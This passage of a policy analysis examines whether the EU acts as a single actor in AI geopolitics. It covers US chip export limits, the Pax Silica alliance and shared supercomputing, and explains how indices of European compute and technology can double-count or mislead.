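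The single market posed a larger difficulty. Under EU law, a German company can ship goods to Poland almost as freely as within Germany. But American export law still applies to a chip after its first sale, so sending one from Germany to Poland could have required American permission. An investor could have avoided the problem by building in Germany, in which case the 17 members would have lost the investment even if they had never reached their quotas.

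The Commission objected at once in a joint statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič. They argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that the EU should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in a joint statement on the Lithuanian foreign ministry's website. They offered to work with both the Commission and Washington. Members of the European Parliament took up the matter in February.

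The EU was fairly cohesive on this occasion. The Commission spoke for the members that faced quotas, although ten others, including the EU's four largest economies, had no limits. But the rule itself did not treat the EU as a single actor. The United States decided chip limits country by country, even though it has to deal with the EU as a single customs territory when trading goods such as cars or cheese.

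The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply. The US Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. European complaints fit the second reason, but the withdrawal is weak evidence of European influence because Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule and the administration wanted to sell more American technology.

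Since then the EU has negotiated over chips as a bloc. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The EU itself buys few chips, so this was largely a prediction about what European companies and governments would do. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that the Commission understood the statement to guarantee Europe's access to advanced semiconductors. That is a generous reading, because the United States promised only to try to facilitate the exports once the EU's security requirements were in line with American ones. In 2026 the Commission was still planning to ask for confirmation.

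Equal treatment also gives little protection if the United States restricts everyone. In June 2026, an American order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, which put all 27 EU members in the same position. Newswav's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* reports that the Commission objected, but the Commission had no European model of similar ability to offer instead.

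### Joining Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the initiative's declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Commission wanted the EU to join as a bloc. It thought membership would help coordinate policy with friendly countries and create openings for European business.

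On 27 March 2026 the member states' representatives failed to approve a mandate for the Commission to negotiate. Paulic, in *Semiconductors*, reports that most supported the Commission but France would have voted against the mandate. The French government feared that Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance, would mainly serve American economic interests and make American technology too dominant. Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, writes that France presented the alliance as an attempt to colonise Europe.

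France was probably not alone in holding up the mandate. Paulic's *Pax Silica—no new date for green light from EU27* reports that seven governments had reservations in March, and The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* notes that Paris disputed reports that it had acted alone. Under the ordinary majority rule, France could not have blocked the mandate by itself, because blocking a proposal requires at least four governments. Either the seven were enough to put a majority in doubt, or the other governments preferred to wait for France.

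Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden pressed for a quick signature in April. France wanted to know how much influence the EU would have in running the initiative. Some governments worried that the United States might use it to divide them. To win them over, the Commission promised to report regularly to the Council, seek its guidance before meetings, and maintain EU unity. It also confirmed that joining would not affect export controls or the screening of foreign investment. Washington gave assurances that the declaration was not legally binding and carried no financial obligations.

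The ambassadors approved the plan on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The EU signed the declaration later that month, as the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). According to XYZ's Polish news report *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, Viola signed for the EU at the State Department in Washington.

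Some EU members also signed separately. Finland and Sweden had joined before the EU. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece signed on the same day as the EU, according to XYZ, although Bertuzzi had listed Greece as a member weeks earlier. Including the EU itself, at least six of the 25 signatories that ITIF counted by August were therefore European. Italy signed a related statement on AI Opportunity, according to Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit*. Thirty-five countries had signed that statement by August.

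Germany and the Netherlands argued for the EU to join so that Europe would present a united front, and then also signed in their own names. These positions can be consistent, because the EU's signature covers only the EU's own powers, while the Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences. In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), the Dutch government also gives national reasons for signing, including jobs and the country's leading role in the chip sector. Bertuzzi reports that pressure on Brussels grew as national governments went ahead by themselves, so weak cohesion early on pushed the members towards a common decision.

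A Verfassungsblog article criticises how the EU joined Pax Silica. The European Parliament legislates on semiconductor policy within the EU, so a binding agreement would have needed its consent. Because the declaration was non-binding, Parliament had no vote and held no debate. Yet Pax Silica has a training programme with Stanford University and a proposed $250 million fund for mining critical minerals. The article argues that leaving such an arrangement can become difficult even without a legal obligation to stay, because companies and governments start to plan around it.

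That warning about what Pax Silica could become is reasonable, but in its first year membership left the EU free to refuse the next step. On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a San Francisco Declaration that treats protecting AI supply chains as a shared task and sets up five working groups. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) lists the signatories, and Britain is the only European country among them. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries had objected to vague definitions, to the American use of the word "superintelligence", and to risks to their freedom to regulate.

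Key4biz's *Prende vita la "dichiarazione di San Francisco" sulla corsa all'AI* reported that the EU was still expected to sign the San Francisco declaration a few days later, together with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. It also notes that the declaration guarantees Europe no share of chip production, data centres or AI models. The EU was cohesive enough to delay its signature, but ten other governments had already settled the text.

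### Shared computing

Members have gone further in pooling supercomputers. In 2018 they set up the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with money from the EU budget and participating countries. It has its own staff and owns or co-owns the machines. The EU gets computing time in proportion to what it paid, and researchers from any member can apply to use that time.

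JUPITER, which opened at Jülich in Germany in 2025, is the largest of these machines. EuroHPC paid half of its €500 million cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. A group of countries that includes Czechia, Estonia and Poland partly owns LUMI, an older machine in Finland. All three were in the quota group of the American tiers in January 2025, but pooling made the tiers less important here, because a quota on chips delivered to Poland would not have reduced Poland's share of a computer in Finland.

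The Commission now wants much larger sites. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports plans for seven "AI gigafactories", for which the EU is mobilising around €30 billion, much of it from private investors. The Commission originally planned about 100,000 advanced chips for each site, enough to train a frontier model by California's definition.

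The sums are modest next to those of the leading developers. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Their computing power is roughly 1.4 percent of what Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI at the end of 2025. The €30 billion for all seven gigafactories is less than OpenAI has committed to spend on compute for 2026 alone. The EU will probably also have to use American chips in the gigafactories, as it did in JUPITER, so they will give Europe more compute without making it independent of the United States.

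A shared computer would not give the EU a shared developer. If Mistral trained a frontier model in an EU gigafactory, the company would still be French, and its owners would decide what to do with the model. The EU could set conditions for using the gigafactory, but it would not direct Mistral's staff.

### NATO, the African Union and ASEAN

Other groups of states look much less like single actors in AI, with the partial exception of NATO. The table is a rough application of the same four tests.

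| Organisation | Recognition | Authority over AI | Autonomy | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | strong | strong over the market, weak in defence | strong when enforcing market rules | mixed |
| NATO | strong in defence | military standards, no legislation | limited | often strong, but needs all 32 members |
| African Union | growing | mostly advisory | weak | mixed |
| ASEAN | good in its region | voluntary guidance | weak | weak on AI supply chains |

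NATO can do some of what the EU cannot. It has a permanent military command to which members assign forces. It adopted an AI strategy in 2021, revised it in 2024, and in 2025 bought an AI system for its headquarters from the American company Palantir. But NATO decides by consensus, and members can withhold their forces. Its largest member is the United States, so an analyst who lists both as actors counts the United States twice.

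The African Union has 55 members and, unlike many states, a permanent seat in the G20 group of major economies. Its ministers endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, but each government decides whether to act on it. Its binding rules can take years to take effect. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but the convention did not receive the 15 ratifications it needed until 2023.

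Like the EU, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has legal personality, but its eleven members decide by consultation and consensus. Its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, while Malaysia hosts data centres that Chinese companies use. ASEAN cannot make either country change its policy. Analysts who want to include the region will usually do better to list Singapore and Malaysia separately.

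### The case for and against

Those who call the EU a major actor can point to foreign developers that already change their behaviour because of its law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes commitments to assess and reduce severe risks in the most capable ones. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the wider pattern the "Brussels effect": companies that must meet EU rules to reach European customers often apply them everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper than two. If that happens with AI safety rules, the EU will also influence how Americans and Indians use AI.

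The effect is not automatic. Meta refused to sign the code, and Apple chose to sell a different product in Europe. AI companies can do the same if complying would cost more than a delay. Still, the European market is large enough that few leading developers would want to abandon it permanently.

The opposing case is that rules for sellers matter little in a contest over who has the most powerful AI. The EU has no armed forces, and France is its only member with nuclear weapons. Haner and Garcia placed the EU among the leaders in autonomous weapons only by assuming cooperation between members that had not yet happened. The EU also has no frontier developer by the 10²⁶ test. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a company puts a model on the European market, so an American laboratory could largely avoid them by keeping its best system for its own research. In a race to superintelligence,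 that unreleased system might be the most important one.

The first argument is convincing if the race is to win customers and set rules, and the second if it is for military advantage or the lead in frontier models. The EU might still use its trade powers to slow a leader. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law, lets it respond to economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services and exclusion from public contracts, and the Council can trigger it by qualified majority. Using it against American AI companies would take business from them, but it could also cut Europeans off from models they cannot yet replace.

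## Counting the European Union in data

An analyst can add up figures for any group of countries, whether or not the group can act together. The choice of group can reorder a ranking even when every national figure stays the same. The effect is especially large for Europe, which consists of many small and mid-sized countries.

### The Belfer Center's "Europe"

*Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), produced for Harvard University's Belfer Center, rates 25 countries in five technologies. Semiconductors make up 35 percent of the total score, AI 25 percent, biotechnology 20 percent, space 15 percent and quantum technology 5 percent. To choose these weights, the researchers scored each technology from one to five on six criteria, such as geopolitical significance and supply-chain risk. Semiconductors, Europe's weakest field relative to its rivals,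 scored five on all six. Their calculated weight was 33 percent, which the researchers rounded up to 35.

Among individual countries, the United States ranks first and China second. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany follow in that order, and France is eighth, all well behind China. Rosenbach and colleagues also combine France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom into a single entry called Europe, which has about half the United States' score and two thirds of China's. In AI, Europe ranks third, roughly level with China.

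Only five of the seven countries are in the EU, and the EU's other 22 members, including Poland, Sweden and Ireland, are missing. A note defines "Europe" as countries in NATO or the EU, but the group could include only countries that were already among the 25 in the index. Its economy happens to be about as large as the EU's, because Britain and Turkey add nearly $5 trillion of output at 2024 exchange rates, and the 22 missing members would have added a little over $6 trillion. More than a quarter of the group's output comes from outside the EU.

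### How the researchers computed the total

The index uses min-max scaling and weighted sums, like several composite rankings described earlier. For AI, private funding and the number of publications each make up 20 percent of the score. Notable models, ranked supercomputers, and data make up 15 percent each. The accuracy of the best models makes up 10 percent, and regulation and international leadership make up 2.5 percent each.

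Analysts can add up countries' funding but not their rates. The data score depends partly on one such rate, broadband subscriptions per 100 people. Seven countries that each have 40 subscriptions per 100 people have a combined rate of 40, not 280.

The annex describes one such case, in semiconductors, where the researchers averaged the seven countries' "proportion of top 10% publications" instead of summing it. The annex's wording could mean the share of a country's own papers that are among the best, in which case an average makes sense, preferably weighted by each country's number of papers. It could also mean a country's share of the world's best papers, in which case the shares should be added. Seven countries with 2 percent each would have 14 percent together, but averaging would give Europe only 2 percent.

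Other inputs were European totals that the researchers had to divide among countries. Their main source on the chip industry treats the EU as a single region, so they estimated some national shares from companies' revenues. They divided the European Space Agency's launches among its members in proportion to what each pays into the budget, to avoid crediting every member with every launch. The index does not include Belgium and Switzerland, which help pay for the agency, so the European total omits their shares of the launches.

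Computing power is the least reliable part of Europe's AI score. Rosenbach and colleagues rate Europe's as similar to China's, but they measure it by counting machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers, and they acknowledge that such counts overlook AI-specific capacity. Europe has many scientific supercomputers, and adding up seven countries' machines makes the total large. Epoch AI's data on GPU clusters, from a month before the Rosenbach index appeared, put China far ahead of Germany and France.

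Rosenbach and colleagues treat the European total partly as a measure of potential. They write that Europe would need to integrate its markets further and coordinate its political institutions to gain power as a whole. This is sensible, but it raises the question of why only Europe gets a total. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan individually rank third, fourth and seventh, and each beats all of Europe, as they count it, in semiconductors. Adding the three together would produce another strong competitor. The usual reason for not adding them is that they have no common institutions, but the European total includes Britain and Turkey, which are outside the EU's institutions.

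### Rules for shared projects

For its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had to decide where to list projects that several governments share. The index is a database of government-backed projects to build national AI capacity, such as computing clusters, models and datasets. It excludes the United States and China. If a project's budget is published, it must include at least $2 million of public money for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Projects must also have been announced or started since December 2022, although older facilities qualify if they have had AI-specific upgrades since then.

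CNAS uses three kinds of entry for projects that do not match a single country:

| Kind of project | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Programme shared across borders | One entry for the whole programme | OpenEuroLLM, a European language-model project |
| National facility within a wider programme | A separate entry for the host country | LUMI, in Finland |
| Regional project within a country | A separate entry for the region's project | Aina, in Catalonia |

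The database lists EU members individually and puts supranational projects under "European Union". CNAS admits that deciding between the national and supranational levels takes judgement. The rules are reasonable for a catalogue, because a reader looking for Finland's main AI computer will find it under Finland, but they are less suitable for a ranking. A country that leaves AI to its regions can have more entries than one with a single national programme of the same size. Anyone who adds up the European entries also has to check for money listed under both a programme and its parts.

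### Counting a bloc and its members together

A database could double-count part of the spending on JUPITER, a €500 million supercomputer that EuroHPC and German governments paid for jointly. If it listed the full €500 million under Germany and EuroHPC's €250 million under the European Union, both entries would be correct, but they would add up to €750 million.

The Belfer index has a similar problem, because its charts show "Europe" alongside the countries that make it up. A companion report on France, the Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025), says France scores below the average of "the 26 studied countries and regional blocs" in semiconductors. There are only 25 countries, so the 26th entry must be Europe, and France's chip industry counts twice in the average. The companion report also ranks France ninth overall, one place lower than the main report does,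 as one would expect if Europe were ranked above it.

When a dataset has no separate entry for the European Union, adding its members' figures can also inflate the total. In Stanford HAI's national totals, for example, a paper by a French and a German researcher counts for both countries, so adding the totals counts it twice. European researchers often collaborate across borders, so the excess could be considerable.

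Analysts are also likely to count some of the funding for the EU's planned AI gigafactories twice. *EU's 10-billion-euro push for AI gigafactories aims to close tech gap* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes €10 billion of public money that the Commission hopes will attract €20 billion from private investors. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports that 18 member governments have pledged about €3 billion, and that public money cannot exceed 35 percent of the total. If the €3 billion came on top of the €10 billion, the public share would be 39 percent, so the national pledges are probably already part of the €10 billion.

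### The EU, Europe and Brexit

Writers often use "Europe" and "the EU" as synonyms. In *The AI race*, Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) count three foundation models for "all of Europe combined", compared with 40 for the United States and 15 for China. In the next paragraph, they conclude that the European Union is losing the race. Il Sole 24 Ore's *USA, China and Europe* describes the Belfer index's Europe as a "united bloc" of six countries, leaving out Turkey.

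| Unit | EU members included | Others included |
|---|---|---|
| "Europe" in the Belfer index | 5 | Turkey, United Kingdom |
| The same "Europe" according to Il Sole 24 Ore | 5 | United Kingdom |
| The EU since February 2020 | 27 | none |

Whether a count of Europe includes Britain usually makes the most difference. If DeepMind's models counted as British, France and Britain together could have had as many as 14 notable models in 2025 instead of two, but only one would be French. A writer who says that Europe is strong in frontier AI may therefore be right only about London, which is outside the area where the AI Act applies.

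Figures labelled "EU" can cover different sets of members. Britain accounted for close to a fifth of Haner and Garcia's total for the EU's defence budgets. Comparing that total with one for today's 27 members would show a large fall even if none of them had cut spending. They would have had to raise their spending by nearly a quarter to match the old total.

Analysts usually handle changes in membership by applying today's membership to earlier years. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes many series this way. Changes in membership affect percentages less than totals. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), written for a proposed law on cloud computing and AI, finds that the share of EU enterprises buying cloud services rose from 18 percent in 2014 to 53 percent in 2025. Britain was a member only at the start of that period, but no plausible British figure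 could explain so large a rise. Britain's departure would affect a total for data centres much more, because London is one of the five large markets that the industry groups as "FLAPD", along with Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin.

### Five clusters of 20,000 chips

A total can have the right members, count everything once and still mislead if nobody can use the resources together. Suppose one country has a cluster of 100,000 H100s and five others have 20,000 each. Both groups have 100,000 chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, they compare as follows:

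| | One cluster of 100,000 | Each cluster of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| FLOP in a 90-day training run | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Days needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 | 145 |

In 90 days, the large cluster could train a model using three times California's compute threshold for a frontier model. The five smaller clusters would do just as many calculations in total, but they would produce five weaker models, each below the threshold. A developer could reach the threshold by running one small cluster for five months, but by then its rivals might have released something better.

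The difference is much smaller for work that divides easily among sites, such as answering users' questions, running small experiments and most scientific projects. If each of the five countries wanted a chatbot for its public services, five clusters could even be better, since a power cut at one would not stop the others.

The real European figures resemble the example. The European think tank interface describes 19 publicly supported "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each. At full size, they would have 475,000 in total, more than four times the minimum for one gigafactory, but no single site would have more than a quarter of that minimum.

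Distributed training, in which data centres in different places work on one model, could make the total more meaningful. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) find in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that the techniques have matured rapidly since 2023 and could turn Europe's scattered clusters into a single resource for frontier training. If the five clusters in the example lost a fifth of their speed by working this way, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days, only a week later than the single large cluster.

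Distributed training adds no chips, however, and the chips' owners still have to agree to use them on the same model. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect it to make political coordination easier, because more countries could host part of the project. They also recommend better fibre connections and clearer rules on moving training data between EU members, which suggests that Europe is not yet ready to treat its clusters as one.

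### The EU's share of world compute

Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026) gives Europe about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 75 percent. 冯 (2026), in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*, reports that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, put the EU's share below 5 percent and also gave the United States 75 percent. Dagens PS's *EU satsar över 100 miljarder* adds 15 percent for China and attributes the figures to Epoch AI. The American and Chinese shares match Epoch AI's snapshot of May 2025, so these reports may all be repeating one old estimate.

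Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, draws on its own database of data centres. It assumes that Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's compute, down from between 6 and 7 percent in early 2025. It counts Britain and Norway as part of Europe, so the EU's own share must be lower. If those two countries host a fifth of Europe's compute, the EU has about 4 percent of the world's total.

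The best available estimate of the EU's share is 4 to 5 percent. That would be 0.8 to 1 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, less than Epoch AI's lowest plausible figure for OpenAI alone.

Mixing sources can produce a much lower figure. In a RAND report, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele put Europe's operational capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. Dividing that by Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million gives 0.7 percent. But they also put American capacity at only 1.4 million, about a tenth of what the customs data imply, so their count must be leaving out most of the chips in both places. The ratio within the report is more useful. Europe has about 9 percent of American capacity, which would be 6 to 7 percent of the world's compute if the United States has 72 to 75 percent.

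How Europe compares with China depends on the unit of compute. Europe 2031 gives China 11.5 percent of the world's compute when measured by electrical power, but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computation with the same electricity. China therefore has twice as much compute as Europe when measured by power, but about the same in H100-equivalents. The Chinese and European shares also rest on different kinds of data, since the Chinese share is based on who owns chips and the European share on where data centres are located.

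Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would add substantially to what the EU has now, but other countries are building too. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will rise to 8 percent in 2028 and fall back to slightly above 5 percent by 2031, even if companies complete most of their announced European projects.

### When a total is fair

A total for the EU is fair if it covers all the members, counts each resource once, and includes only resources that the members can use together for the purpose in question. A count of consumers usually meets these conditions, because the single market has one set of rules for AI products and a developer that breaks them can lose access to all 27 countries. It would not be fair to count nuclear weapons as an EU resource, since France alone decides whether to use its own.

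Covering all the members is the easiest condition to meet. The *Sovereignty Index*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), builds its EU score for technology and five other fields from the scores of all 27 members. It also gives credit for cooperation outside the EU framework, so it measures what members contribute to Europe's capacity to act more than what EU institutions control. ECFR warns that other powers could exploit weak links among the members, and a high overall score could hide a weak link.

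Analysts should count computing capacity in Europe as European for some purposes only. According to Draghi, most of the data centres now under construction in Europe serve American technology companies, and Nscale, a cloud company that operates in Europe, sells most of its capacity to American buyers. An analyst can fairly include the chips in such data centres when asking what European governments could tax, inspect or shut down, but they are a poor guide to what European developers could train. Draghi wants European companies to pool their orders for computing capacity, as ASML and several others have begun to do with Mistral. That would let Europeans use more of the chips on their territory.

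The gigafactories will combine EU and national spending. Governments that take part must promise to buy computing time from their own national project. Nine of the 27 governments, including Romania's, have pledged nothing, and the Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment. An EU total could reasonably include the time that EU money pays for, but the time a government buys for itself belongs in that country's figures.
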